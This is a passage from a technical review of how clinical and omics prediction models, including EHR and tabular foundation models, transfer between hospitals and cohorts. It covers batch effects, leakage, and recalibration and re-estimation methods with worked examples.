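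This is a large saving, but hospital B, where 5% of patients have the outcome, would need about 1,280 admissions to find the 64 patients with the outcome for a balanced sample of 128. Guo and colleagues also tuned the classifier on a full-size validation set, which a hospital with few labels wouldn't have. Continued pretraining needed 60% to 90% fewer patients than pretraining from scratch, but it still needed the unlabelled records of more than 100,000 people at each site. A hospital without those records, or the computers to process them, could use only the frozen network. On MIMIC-IV, the frozen network had no advantage over boosted trees once the balanced samples had 512 labelled patients.

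The Stanford network transferred better than the networks from the other two sites. Guo and colleagues attribute this to its larger and more varied set of training patients. That set also included children from Stanford's children's hospital, so Toronto's patients differed less from it than from the Boston network's training patients.

### When the codes don't match

The Stanford network processed 51% fewer coded events at SickKids than the local network did, and 31% fewer on MIMIC-IV, because many local codes weren't in its vocabulary. In *PORTER*, Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such gaps. They pretrained two networks at SickKids that differed only in how they read events. One used a fixed vocabulary, in which each entry combined a code with a range of values. The other, PORTER, used a text model to convert each event's written name into numbers, so it could process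 any event with a readable name.

On 36 outcomes in MIMIC-IV, the fixed-vocabulary network dropped 69% of events and reached a mean AUROC of 0.810. PORTER dropped none and reached 0.823, and a fixed-vocabulary network pretrained on MIMIC-IV reached 0.848. PORTER therefore closed only about a third of the gap between the two fixed-vocabulary networks. Dropping events lowered AUROC less than one might expect, perhaps because the team refitted every classifier on MIMIC-IV outcomes and so made the most of the remaining events.

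Another experiment isolated the effect of names by keeping the same SickKids patients and outcomes but replacing the standard event names with the hospital's own. Only two of the many thousands of event descriptions were unchanged. PORTER's mean AUROC was 0.848 under the new names, compared with 0.873 for a network pretrained on them. The AUROC was 0.780 when the team replaced the text model with random numbers for each name. A network that can use the meaning of names therefore loses much less performance when the names change, but it still loses some even when the patients are identical.

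PORTER also avoids most unit errors, because it records where a value lies relative to the hospital's own reference range, with 0 for the lower limit and 1 for the upper. Suppose the normal range for creatinine is 0.6 to 1.2 mg/dL at hospital A and 53 to 106 µmol/L at hospital B. A result of 1.4 at A would be recorded as 124 at B, and both become about 1.3. This works only where the record includes a reference range.

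#### A Stanford network in Italy

Nicora, Negri and colleagues (*Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, 2026) used the frozen Stanford network to predict how many days patients would stay at a hospital in Pavia. They first translated local codes into the Stanford vocabulary, sometimes replacing a missing code with a broader one. The translation covered 98% of diagnosis codes and 69% of laboratory tests, but only 36% of drugs.

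The main measure was R², the share of the variation in length of stay (on a logarithmic scale) that a model explains. The best model using the network's summaries reached 0.705, and the best model using counts reached 0.685. Their typical errors were 3.0 and about 3.1 days, so the difference would hardly matter for planning beds. Counts did slightly better in rehabilitation and oncology.

The result is more surprising when patients are split by number of admissions. The network's best R² was higher than that of counts for patients with a single admission (0.797 against 0.726) but lower for patients with several (0.618 against 0.679), although a sequence model ought to gain most from long histories. Nicora and colleagues suggest that returning patients are more varied, but that would make prediction harder for both methods and doesn't explain why counts did better for these patients.

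The team also trained on admissions before 2019 and tested on those after 2020. R² was 0.65 with the network and 0.608 with counts. Compared with the main test, R² fell by 0.055 with the network and 0.077 with counts. This small advantage for the network is in the same direction as the 2023 Stanford result.

### Comparisons with models on counts

Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), in *FoMoH*, compared six sequence models with boosted trees and logistic regression on 14 outcomes at Columbia University's medical centre in New York. They pretrained all six there, on the records of about five million patients. They also tested one network, MAMBA, with weights that Stanford had pretrained, and fitted only its classifier at Columbia. The table shows average ranks among the eight entries, where 1 is best:

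| Model | AUROC, all labelled patients | AUROC, 100 labelled patients | Brier score, all | Brier score, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEHR-GPT, the best sequence model on AUROC | 2.07 | 2.50 | 3.07 | 3.43 |
| Best model on counts | 3.43 | 4.64 | 3.07 | 1.79 |
| MAMBA, pretrained at Columbia | 3.79 | 5.14 | 3.57 | 5.07 |
| MAMBA, pretrained at Stanford | 7.64 | 6.07 | 6.14 | 6.00 |

When all the labelled patients were available, the network fell from the middle of the ranking at Stanford to the bottom at Columbia. It did worse than the count-based models for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia and osteoporosis. Pang and colleagues point to differences in patients and to codes that the Stanford network didn't recognise. They couldn't test a second Stanford network, MOTOR, because its developers hadn't given enough information about laboratory units. The ranks don't show how large the differences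 in performance were. Count-based models often beat every sequence model on rare outcomes.

Models trained on counts of diagnosis and drug codes can also match a sequence model at the hospital that pretrained it. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) grouped the codes into 388 categories, counted each patient's codes in the past year and before it, and gave the counts to boosted trees and to TabPFN. For predictions at each patient's earliest eligible visit, the better of these two models had a higher AUROC than the sequence model, CLMBR, on seven of eight outcomes (all but lupus), usually by 0.02 to 0.06. Using TabPFN as the classifier on CLMBR's summaries usually improved CLMBR's predictions, but not enough to change the overall result.

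The data came from Stanford, where CLMBR should do best. Grouping the codes improved the count-based models in every task, which may explain why they did so well. Guo and colleagues used ungrouped codes in their 2023 comparison, though they got similar results when they replaced logistic regression with boosted trees.

Other recent work favours the sequence models. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) reports that a sequence model with 2.4 billion parameters beat boosted trees on all seven outcomes in its US comparison. The sequence model's AUROC was 0.950 against 0.915 for acute coronary syndrome, and 0.931 against 0.743 for liver cancer. But the two boosted-tree programs differed by 0.17 on lung cancer, so at least one was probably badly tuned. Which kind of model does better can also depend on the outcome. In Columbia data from *One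 Loss to Rule Them All* (2026), the best sequence models reached 0.963 for mortality, against 0.875 for boosted trees, but the trees were slightly ahead for stroke.

### Which comparisons involve a new hospital

In most of these studies, the team trained the classifier on outcomes from the hospital where they tested it. RAVEN, the model in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026), is an exception. Its developers pretrained it at NYU Langone in New York, then predicted new diagnoses at Stanford with it, without using any Stanford outcomes. It was competitive with locally trained models on certain conditions. All the comparison models were trained on Stanford patients, so the result doesn't show whether a logistic regression trained at NYU would have transferred equally well.

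| Study | Network pretrained at | Classifier fitted at | Tested at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, later years | Stanford | Stanford, 2009–2012 | Stanford, up to 2021 |
| Gao and colleagues | Stanford | Stanford | Stanford |
| Pang and colleagues, six models | Columbia | Columbia | Columbia |
| Pang and colleagues, moved network | Stanford | Columbia | Columbia |
| Guo and colleagues, shared network | Stanford | Toronto or Boston | The same hospital |
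| Guo and colleagues, PORTER | Toronto | Boston | Boston |
| Nicora and colleagues | Stanford | Pavia | Pavia, including later years |
| RAVEN | New York | No classifier | Stanford |

None of these studies fits a classifier at one hospital and tests it at another, as hospital B would with a finished model from A. Fitting the classifier locally hides much of the shift. In the shared-network study, 0.6% of patients died in hospital in Toronto and 3.6% in Boston, while 6.0% were readmitted in Toronto and 0.6% in Boston. If event rates were the only difference, a classifier from Toronto would have put the odds of death in Boston about 6.6 times too low and the odds of readmission about 11 times too high. The classifiers were well calibrated at both sites, but they had already learned the local rates.

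## Testing omics models across cohorts

Most models discussed so far use dozens or hundreds of columns from thousands of patients. An omics table usually has more columns than patients. It might list the activity of every gene in a tumour sample, or the share of each bacterial species in a stool sample, for about a hundred people. The laboratory that processed the samples also affects nearly every column. A model can therefore look excellent in the study that produced it and fail on samples from hospital B, even if B's patients have the same disease.

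### What is different about omics tables

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of Gut Microbiome as an Independent Diagnostic Tool for 20 Diseases*, collected 83 cohorts with data on gut bacteria. The median cohort had 48 people with the disease and 47 without. With so few people and hundreds or thousands of measurements per person, a flexible model can nearly always find a combination that separates the two groups, whether by chance or because of how the study recruited patients and handled samples.

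Wirbel, Pyl and colleagues, in *Meta-analysis of fecal metagenomes reveals global microbial signatures*, show that models with more features can do better within a study but lose more performance in others. They built models that detect colorectal cancer from stool samples in five studies. Models that used the abundance of individual bacterial genes had a cross-validated AUROC of at least 0.96 within every study, but only 0.60 to 0.79 in the others. Models that used 849 species had a lower AUROC within each study, at 0.69 to 0.92, but it fell by only 0.07 on average in the others.

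Microbiome data have two further peculiarities. The first is that the abundances in a row sum to one, because the sequencing machine measures each species' share of the DNA and not the number of bacteria. Suppose a gut contains 50 billion cells of species P, 30 billion of Q and 20 billion of R. If P doubles, the shares change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 67%, 20% and 13%. Q and R seem to have declined, although nothing happened to them. Analysts often apply the centred log-ratio to each row:

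clr(xᵢ) = ln(xᵢ / g(x)), where g(x) is the geometric mean of the row.

The difference between the values for Q and R is then ln(30/20) before and after P doubles.

The data also contain many zeros, which have no logarithm. *Cross-cohort generalization limitations in gut microbiome-based Alzheimer's disease classifiers* (Chakravarthy, 2026) combined 509 stool samples and 396 genera (groups of related species), and 75% of the values were zero. A zero can mean that the genus is absent or that the laboratory read too little DNA to find it, and how often the second happens depends on the laboratory. *Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts* (Garg, 2026) pooled four cohorts with a total of 283 cancer patients, and the number of usable DNA reads per sample ranged from 2 million to 56 million. Analysts replace the zeros with a small number before taking logarithms,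 and in Garg's data the choice of that number changed the apparent difference between cohorts by up to a factor of two.

### How a model learns the laboratory

A batch is a group of samples that one laboratory processed together. Suppose a gene has nothing to do with a disease, but laboratory 1 measures it as 7 in everybody and laboratory 2 measures it as 5. A team has samples from 100 people with the disease (cases) and 100 without (controls), and trains a model on this gene:

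| Cases / controls at laboratory 1 | Cases / controls at laboratory 2 | Predicted risk at a reading of 7 | Predicted risk at a reading of 5 | AUROC, random split | AUROC within one laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | Impossible to calculate |
| 90 / 10 | 10 / 90 | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The gene is useless in all three designs. If hospital B's laboratory also reads 7 for everybody, the model from the second row gives every patient there a 90% risk. *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* calls the first row's design, where each batch contains only one condition, "extreme yet not uncommon". Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014) found in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates* that cross-validation on such designs can badly misstate how well a model will work.

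The easiest safeguard is to count the cases and controls in each batch before looking at any measurements. If a batch has only cases or only controls, no later analysis can separate the effects of disease from those of the batch with certainty.

### Checking for batch effects

The usual first check is to plot patients along the first two principal components, the directions in which their data differ most. The team colours the points by batch and then by disease. For gene-expression data on triple-negative breast cancer, *Reassessment of Reliability and Reproducibility for Triple-Negative Breast Cancer Subtyping* reports that every dataset formed its own cluster before correction. Garg's immunotherapy patients also grouped by cohort, and colouring them by response to treatment showed no pattern. The plot shows only the largest differences, so a disease that affects twenty genes out of twenty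 thousand may not appear in it even if a model could detect it.

A method called PERMANOVA quantifies what the plot shows by computing R², the share of the variation between patients' rows that a grouping explains. Garg notes that a meaningless grouping still explains (g − 1)/(n − 1) on average, where g is the number of groups and n the number of patients. With 283 patients, that is 0.35% for two response groups and 1.06% for four cohorts. The observed values were 0.39% for response and 10.56% for cohort, so the cohort explained 9.5 percentage points more than chance, while the response explained almost no more than chance. Such differences can also arise outside the laboratory. One of the four cohorts came from a single study with one sequencing platform and five recruiting sites, and the site still explained 7 percentage points more than chance.

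The second check is to predict the batch from the data, using a domain classifier like the one the team used to compare hospital records. In *CRC-TrustBench*, Zhang, Cidan and colleagues (2026) tried this on 1,953 stool samples from 15 studies, 897 of them from people with colorectal cancer. A model given only the bacterial data identified which study each sample came from with an average F1 of 0.77, where guessing would score below 0.1. The model might have recognised studies with many cancer patients from the cancer alone, so the researchers repeated the test with the diagnoses balanced, and F1 was 0.78.

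Neither check shows whether a disease model will fail. In the same data, 99% of the 2,543 species differed more by study than by diagnosis, yet models still detected cancer in studies they were not trained on. Wirbel and colleagues found the same pattern overall, but 26 of the 29 species most strongly linked to cancer varied more with the disease than with the study. A model can work across cohorts if it relies on those few species. Garg's software advises against pooling cohorts when the cohort effect is much larger than the disease effect, and it did so for four colorectal cancer cohorts. That advice looks too strict for a disease whose signal carries over well between cohorts.

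Leave-one-study-out validation, the omics counterpart of leaving out one hospital at a time, directly tests how a model performs on a new cohort. Zhang, Cidan and colleagues repeated the species selection, zero replacement and scaling without the held-out study, and rejected 28 published versions of the data that had already been corrected or filtered as a whole. A random split is a poor substitute because a model can score better by recognising which study a sample came from. One of their 15 studies contained 74 healthy people and no cancer patients, and another contained 11 cancer patients and no healthy people. Neither study gives an AUROC when held out, because the calculation needs both groups.

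Leave-one-study-out results can still mislead if a team tries many analyses and reports the one that scores best, because the held-out studies were then used to choose it. *Benchmarking and optimizing microbiome-based bioinformatics workflow for non-invasive detection of intestinal tumors* (2025) compared 6,468 combinations of methods on 4,217 stool samples. With that many candidates, the separate test on an independent dataset is more trustworthy than the best leave-one-study-out result.

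### Batch correction and how it leaks

Batch correction tries to remove the laboratory's mark before anyone trains a model. ComBat, the best-known method, came from gene-expression research. Chen, Grennan and colleagues (2011), in *Removing Batch Effects in Analysis of Expression Microarray Data*, compared it with five other programs, and it did best on most measures. *Removing batch effects from purified plasma cell gene expression microarrays* describes the calculation, which has four steps:

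1. For each gene, subtract the overall mean α and the part Xβ that known covariates such as age explain, then divide by the standard deviation σ. This gives Z = (Y − α − Xβ)/σ for a measurement Y.
2. For each batch, estimate how far the gene's Z values lie from zero (γ) and how widely they spread (δ).
3. Pull these estimates towards the typical values for all genes in that batch, because a batch of ten samples gives noisy estimates for any single gene.
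4. Compute the corrected value, σ(Z − γ)/δ + α + Xβ.

In the 50/50 design above, ComBat would move both laboratories' readings to about 6, which would solve the problem. In the 100/0 design, the gap between the laboratories is also the gap between cases and controls, so ComBat can't remove one without removing the other.

Analysts often try to protect the disease signal by including the outcome among the covariates in X. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, warn that this can produce exaggerated confidence when the groups are spread unevenly over the batches. In the 90/10 design, for example, only comparisons within a laboratory separate the disease from the batch, and each laboratory has just ten patients in its smaller group, so the estimated difference between cases and controls is noisy. The correction shifts the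 data from the two laboratories so that the difference across all 200 patients matches this noisy estimate. If analysts then test the corrected data as an ordinary comparison of 100 people with 100, about 24% of genes with no link to the disease would pass at the 5% level, leaving aside the adjustments in step 3. With 5,000 such genes, that is 1,200 false findings instead of 250.

If the team corrects the whole table in this way before splitting off test patients, the test patients' outcomes will have helped set those differences. This is the same leak as selecting features on data that includes the test patients. In an early analysis, Garg corrected all the data before cross-validation and got an AUROC of 0.995. With the correction moved inside the training folds, the best AUROC in the main cross-validation of the pooled cohorts was 0.55, which could easily be due to chance.

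Using the test patients' measurements without their outcomes seems to do much less harm. Chakravarthy corrected Alzheimer's cohorts with two methods that used the held-out cohort's bacterial data but not its diagnoses, and the average AUROC changed by at most 0.007. Hospital B would have to work this way anyway, since it doesn't know its new patients' outcomes. It would also need a group of samples to estimate its laboratory's offset, so it couldn't correct the first patient's sample until it had collected more.

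Even a properly done batch correction can remove real differences between hospitals. Suppose a protein averages 2 units higher in people with the outcome, and 20% of patients at hospital A have the outcome compared with 5% at hospital B. Hospital A's average will be 0.3 units higher even if the two laboratories measure the protein identically. ComBat treats this difference as a laboratory offset and removes it, which makes hospital B's patients look sicker than they are.

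A faulty transformation can also create a signal. *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) re-analysed a study whose models had used microbial DNA to distinguish 33 types of cancer almost perfectly. Most of the sequences that the study counted as bacterial were human. The transformation of the raw data had also given the cancers an artificial signature, even for microbes that nobody had detected. The original team defended its results in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. According to *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, the errors, including the batch normalisation, eventually led to the original study's retraction.

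### How well omics models transfer

Colorectal cancer is the best case for models that read gut bacteria. The table compares it with other conditions:

| Condition | Analysis | AUROC in the same cohorts | AUROC in other cohorts | Training data for the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer | Wirbel and colleagues, five studies | 0.69 to 0.92 | 0.71 to 0.91 | All the other studies |
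| Colorectal cancer | Zhang, Cidan and colleagues, 15 studies | 0.857 | 0.827 | All the other studies |
| Seven intestinal diseases | Li and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.73 | One other cohort |
| All 20 diseases | Li and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.64 | One other cohort |
| Alzheimer's disease | Chakravarthy, four cohorts | 0.774 | 0.641 | All the other cohorts |

The rows for Zhang, Cidan and colleagues and for Chakravarthy show results for boosted trees. The 0.857 is the average of 30 random splits. The main random split in *CRC-TrustBench* gave 0.874, which would make the loss look about 50% larger. Holding out whole countries instead of studies gave an AUROC of 0.821.

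Training on several studies accounts for much of this success. In the analysis by Wirbel and colleagues, a model trained on four studies had an AUROC 0.076 higher on the fifth than models trained on a single study, about as much as single-study models lost when tested on a different study. At a threshold that flagged 10% of people without cancer, the model flagged a similar share of patients with diabetes, Parkinson's disease or inflammatory bowel disease (9% to 13%). This check matters for a hospital because its patients without cancer often have other conditions. Pekel, Karcher and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-analysis reveals microbiome signatures for colorectal cancer*, extended the evidence to 27 studies and 6,779 samples and again found that the signatures generalise, including between younger and older patients.

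A model can rank people well and still predict unusable risks. In *CRC-TrustBench*, 46% of people had cancer, because researchers recruited cases and controls in similar numbers. If 5% of the people tested at hospital B had cancer and nothing else differed, the true odds of cancer would be about a sixteenth of the predicted odds.

The results are much worse for the 13 diseases that Li and colleagues didn't class as intestinal, with an average AUROC of 0.54 in another cohort. They suggest that intestinal diseases change gut bacteria directly and strongly enough to outweigh differences in diet, drugs and laboratory methods. Two intestinal conditions with milder effects fit this explanation, with AUROCs of 0.59 for adenomas (growths that can become cancer) and 0.55 for irritable bowel syndrome. Pooling cohorts raised the AUROC for autism and Parkinson's disease, but only to about 0.6. Li and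 colleagues estimate that reaching 0.70 would take 1,600 samples for autism and 2,400 for Parkinson's disease, if the gains continue in a straight line.

Batch correction can't fix a model if the relationship between the features and the disease differs between places. A review that Chakravarthy cites found more *Bacteroides* bacteria in North American patients with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment than in healthy people, but fewer in Chinese patients. ComBat can shift and rescale a feature, but it can't reverse the feature's relationship with the disease. Such a change in the relationship is called concept shift, and detecting it requires outcomes from the new place.

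Leave-one-study-out validation can also miss a confounder that the studies share. Many people with type 2 diabetes take metformin, which changes the gut bacteria in a similar way everywhere. A model could learn to detect the drug instead of the disease and do well in every held-out study, but miss patients who haven't started treatment.

These difficulties occur in tumour genetic data as well as bacterial data. Garg combined three melanoma cohorts totalling 223 patients, using the number of mutations in each tumour and 63 columns recording whether particular genes had mutated. Differences between cohorts explained 13.4 percentage points more of the variation than chance would, while response to immunotherapy explained 0.75 more. The median mutation count was 4.7 in one cohort, 6.5 in another and 13.1 in the third, so a cut-off of 6.5 would label most patients in the first cohort "low" and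 most in the third "high". Models trained on two cohorts had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.62 on one held-out cohort and 0.34 to 0.45 on another. However, there was little predictive performance to lose between cohorts, since a model trained and tested within the largest cohort reached only 0.51.

### Foundation models across real cohorts

*Systematic benchmarking of foundation models and classical baselines for microbiome-based disease prediction* is the broadest comparison on real differences between cohorts. It covers 83 cohorts and 20 diseases, as does the study by Li and colleagues, so the two probably use the same collection. The benchmark tested models within cohorts, from one cohort to another, and with one study left out of training. TabPFN did well without tuning and was competitive across cohorts, but it didn't consistently beat well-tuned logistic regression and random forests. Batch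 correction gave small, uneven gains. If the collections are the same, TabPFN was competitive with weak baselines, since Li and colleagues' logistic regressions averaged 0.64 in other cohorts.

The benchmark also included MGM, a foundation model pretrained on microbiome samples. It generally did worse than the best ordinary methods, and its results varied by disease. *MGM as a Large‐Scale Pretrained Foundation Model for Microbiome Analyses* reports that MGM beat other methods, with an average AUROC of 0.99 in one cross-validation. That test involved classifying microbial communities within a single large collection, not detecting a disease in a new cohort.

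Pretraining may help most when labelled patients are scarce. *Self-supervised learning enables robust microbiome predictions in data-limited and cross-cohort settings* describes models pretrained on 85,364 stool samples. With very few labelled people, the models' summaries predicted age with a correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.06 for the raw abundances. Even the higher correlation explains only about 2% of the variation in age.

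There is less evidence about transfer for gene expression. *Combining BulkFormer and TabPFN to predict post-transplant function from kidney biopsies* used TabPFN-2.5 to predict whether a transplanted kidney would be slow to start working, from the activity of about 20,000 genes or a shorter summary of it. The researchers had two cohorts but tested the model separately within each, leaving out one kidney at a time, so the results don't show whether context rows from one cohort would work for predictions in the other.

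### Simulated shifts in the new samples

Perciballi, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts*, tested what happens when only the new samples change. They used six gut-bacteria datasets with 54 to 344 people and 381 to 572 species. The models were TabPFN, TabICL, TabDPT (pretrained on real tables), ConTextTab (which also reads the column names), random forest and XGBoost. The foundation models received unaltered context rows, and the researchers altered the new rows in one of three ways:

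- They removed the most abundant species, up to half of all species.
- They turned low abundances into zeros, until as many as 99% of the cells were zero.
- They filled zeros with values that the same species had in other people, until as few as 1% of the cells were zero.

They set aside the species most useful for prediction and altered only the rest, which they call uninformative. After each change, they rescaled the row to sum to one.

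Every model did significantly worse under at least one kind of change. Filling in zeros hurt performance the most. It lowered TabDPT's AUROC by up to 0.32 and made TabDPT significantly worse in 23 of 30 combinations of dataset and severity, compared with 16 for TabICL and 12 for ConTextTab. Random forest, XGBoost and TabPFN were less affected. Adding zeros lowered AUROC by up to about 0.12 for TabICL and ConTextTab but raised it by as much as 0.20 for TabDPT. Removing species did little harm on most datasets and improved both tree models on one of them.

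Perciballi and colleagues attribute the fragility of TabICL and ConTextTab to realistic distributions the models learned in pretraining. That can't be right for TabICL, which learned from synthetic tables, as the same paper notes. They attribute TabDPT's fragility to its having learned from tables with many zeros. Another possible cause is that TabDPT accepts only 100 columns, so the software first compressed several hundred species into 100 combinations, and filling in zeros changes most of those combinations at once. TabDPT was also the weakest model on four of the six datasets before any alteration.

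The model whose performance drops the most isn't always the worst one. On a dataset of 96 European women, some with type 2 diabetes, extra zeros lowered TabICL's AUROC by up to 10 points from 0.82. It still ranked these women better than random forest did on unaltered data (0.66), though both figures are uncertain with so few women. The drop in AUROC also doesn't reflect every change in a model's predictions. On the inflammatory bowel disease data, extra zeros lowered ConTextTab's AUROC by up to 11 points, but at the highest severity they changed the predicted class of about 85% of the people. At a hospital that used a fixed alert threshold, alerts would have changed for most patients.

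The simulated changes were harsh, partly because the "uninformative" species they altered could still predict the disease almost as well as the full table. Perciballi and colleagues chose which species to protect by removing the most useful ones in turn until a random forest's AUROC fell by more than 3 points, and they altered the rest. Some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from lost information about the disease, which would hurt any model. Filling nearly all the zeros also produces samples unlike any real stool, with almost every species present at a normal level. Perciballi and colleagues say that realistic values would lie just above the detection limit.

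They could have measured a real shift with the same data, because two of the six datasets were separate liver cirrhosis cohorts of 178 and 54 people. They cross-validated within each cohort instead of using one as context for the other.

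## Repairing the model and deciding whether to use it

A model that fails its local test may still be usable after a small repair. The team should fix wrong units, codes and outcome definitions before anything else, because every other repair would build those errors into the model. The table lists the remaining repairs by how much data each needs from hospital B. Here p is the risk that A's model predicts, p′ is the repaired risk, π_A and π_B are the event rates at the two hospitals, and D_A and D_B are their labelled patients:

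| Repair | Formula | Local data, for an event rate near 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Event-rate correction | logit(p′) = logit(p) + logit(π_B) − logit(π_A) | The event rate alone |
| New intercept | logit(p′) = a + logit(p) | Outcomes of several hundred patients |
| New intercept and slope | logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p) | Outcomes of one or two thousand |
| Re-estimated model | logit(p′) = α + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ | Outcomes of several thousand |
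| Local context rows (tabular foundation models only) | p′ = P(y = 1 given x and D_B), or given x, D_A and D_B | Depends on the mix of rows |

The patient numbers are rough guides. Whichever repair the team chooses, it has to test the repaired model on local patients whose data it did not use for the repair.

### Correcting for the event rate

If A's model predicts a 30% risk for a patient at B, the odds are 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. The correction multiplies these odds by 0.21, the factor worked out earlier for these two event rates. The new odds are 0.090, which is a risk of 8.3%.

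This is right only if the model was calibrated at A and the hospitals differ by pure label shift. The single yes/no laboratory test from the first section shows what happens otherwise, with a true event rate of 5% at B in every column:

| At hospital B | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk if the test is positive | 69% | 32% | 15% |
| Corrected risk if the test is positive | 32% | 32% | 32% |
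| Average corrected risk | 1.7% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

Under covariate shift, A's model was already correct, and the correction makes its predictions less accurate. Under concept shift, the correction removes only part of the error, and the predicted risk for a patient with a positive test is still twice the true risk.

The team can use the last row to check the correction without knowing any individual patient's outcome. If the correction is appropriate, the average corrected risk should equal the event rate used in the formula. An average of 1.7% or 8.8% shows that the hospitals differ in some way that the formula doesn't correct for. An average of 5% is reassuring but doesn't prove the correction is right, because errors in different groups of patients can cancel out.

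The event rate must also come from the same kind of patients as the model's and use the same outcome definition. Sepsis was more than twice as common under one definition as under another at Mass General Brigham, so using the wrong rate there would make every patient's odds wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

### New intercept, new slope

With local outcomes, the team can estimate the correction instead of assuming it. It fits the calibration regression from the first section to B's patients, with the slope fixed at 1 if it wants only a new intercept, and puts the fitted numbers into the formulas above. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* calls the two versions "recalibration-in-the-large" and "logistic calibration". At the concept-shift hospital, with plenty of patients, the repairs would give:

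| | Risk if positive | Risk if negative | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk at B | 15% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| A's model, unchanged | 69% | 2.7% | 20% |
| Event-rate correction | 32% | 0.6% | 8.8% |
| New intercept (a = −2.30) | 18% | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| New intercept and slope (a = −2.19, b = 0.56) | 15% | 1.5% | 5.0% |

The new intercept makes the average prediction right, but the predicted risk for patients with a negative test is a fifth of their true risk. Adding the slope makes the predictions exactly right for both groups. This works only because one yes/no test produces just two risks, which an intercept and a slope can always match. In a model with many inputs, the slope multiplies all the coefficients by the same factor, so it can't correct the model if one input no longer predicts the outcome and the others still do.

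*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* updated a model of the chance of a live birth over several cycles of IVF in three ways. Updating the intercept changed almost nothing, moving it from −0.995 to −0.983. Logistic recalibration multiplied every coefficient by about 0.74, because the original predictions were too extreme. Re-estimation changed individual coefficients much more. For example, the original model gave couples who had ICSI (injection of a single sperm into the egg) 24% higher odds of success than couples who had ordinary IVF. Recalibration reduced this difference to 17%, while re-estimation removed it.

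Neither recalibration method changes how the model ranks patients, as long as the slope is positive. *Effect of model updating strategies* tested diabetes models in a mixed-ancestry population in South Africa. Recalibration improved their calibration, but one model's AUROC stayed at 0.58. Re-estimating some of its coefficients raised this to 0.62, but the 95% intervals (0.49 to 0.67 and 0.53 to 0.72) overlap so much that the gain may be due to chance.

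These repairs are imprecise when the sample is small. With 500 patients and 25 events, the standard error of the intercept is at least 0.2, so the repaired odds could easily be a third too low or half too high. That error is still much smaller than the error in A's model under label shift, which predicts 4.75 times the correct odds. Under the assumptions of the earlier sample-size table, the slope would be uncertain by about 0.4 either way. With so few events, a team would usually do better to update only the intercept, unless the slope is clearly wrong.

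### Re-estimating the model

*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, the TRIPOD-Cluster reporting guideline, notes that simple updates work poorly when the predictors' effects differ between the two sets of patients. Researchers may then have to re-estimate individual effects. For boosted trees, the team can train a new model on B's patients, or keep A's trees and add a few to correct their errors at B.

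The gain over recalibration is often small. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes a model for early pregnancies that ultrasound hasn't located, which predicts whether each one is failing, in the womb or ectopic. In patients from new places, the Brier score (lower is better) was:

| Version of the model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.286 |
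| New intercepts | 0.278 |
| New intercepts and slopes | 0.267 |
| Re-estimated | 0.266 |
| Re-estimated, with more flexible curves | 0.263 |
| Extended with a new predictor, progesterone | 0.262 |

Recalibration accounted for 0.019 of the 0.024 total gain, and plain re-estimation added 0.001. But a closed testing procedure, which uses significance tests to pick the simplest version that fits about as well as the re-estimated one, still selected re-estimation. Significance tests assess whether a gain is real, but the team also needs to know whether it is big enough to matter.

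*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* evaluated ways to update a model repeatedly over time. Every method did better than no updating, but re-estimation never beat recalibration and often needed substantially more data to match it. This is probably because re-estimation has to fit more parameters to the same patients.

### Replacing the context rows

For a tabular foundation model, the counterpart of re-estimation is to change the labelled patient records given to the model as input. A team can do this in minutes because it requires no training, but the choice of records matters a great deal.

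Suppose the context has 4,000 patients from A, 800 with the outcome, and the team adds 500 from B, 25 with the outcome. The event rate in the context falls only from 20% to 18%. Under pure label shift, an ideal network would still predict odds 4.3 times too high for B's patients, compared with 4.75 times before. The new rows are too few to outweigh the old ones, and the network can't distinguish B's patients from A's.

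Adding a column for the hospital would let the network learn that B's patients have a lower risk. Replacing all of A's rows with B's would also give the network the right event rate, but leave it only 25 patients with the outcome to learn from. A third option is to keep A's rows and recalibrate the output, which largely repaired calibration with 500 local patients in Ebrahim's real-data tests. After that step, each foundation model was equivalent to a logistic regression recalibrated the same way. Ease of repair is therefore no reason to choose one over the other. A team with enough patients can try all three options and compare them on patients who are in neither the context nor the recalibration set.

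### Training on several hospitals

Developers can reduce the need for repair by building the model on patients from many hospitals. The usual approach gives each hospital h its own intercept and shares the other coefficients:

logit(p) = α_h + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ, where α_h varies around an average α with standard deviation τ.

A new hospital has no estimate of α_h yet, so it starts with the average. If τ is 0.5, about 95% of hospitals have odds between 0.38 and 2.7 times those at the average hospital for patients with identical inputs. Pooling gives better estimates of the inputs' coefficients, but B still has to estimate its own intercept. This fits the earlier results on complications around birth and on intensive care, where the models' ranking of patients held up better at new hospitals than their predictions of average risk.

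Developers who leave out one hospital at a time can also test ways to repair the model. They correct the event rate or refit the intercept at each left-out hospital, then combine the results. According to TRIPOD-Cluster, Snell and colleagues proposed this way of finding which strategy is most likely to work in a new population. Hospital B would then know, before collecting any outcomes, which repair is most likely to work.

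#### Methods meant to learn site-independent models

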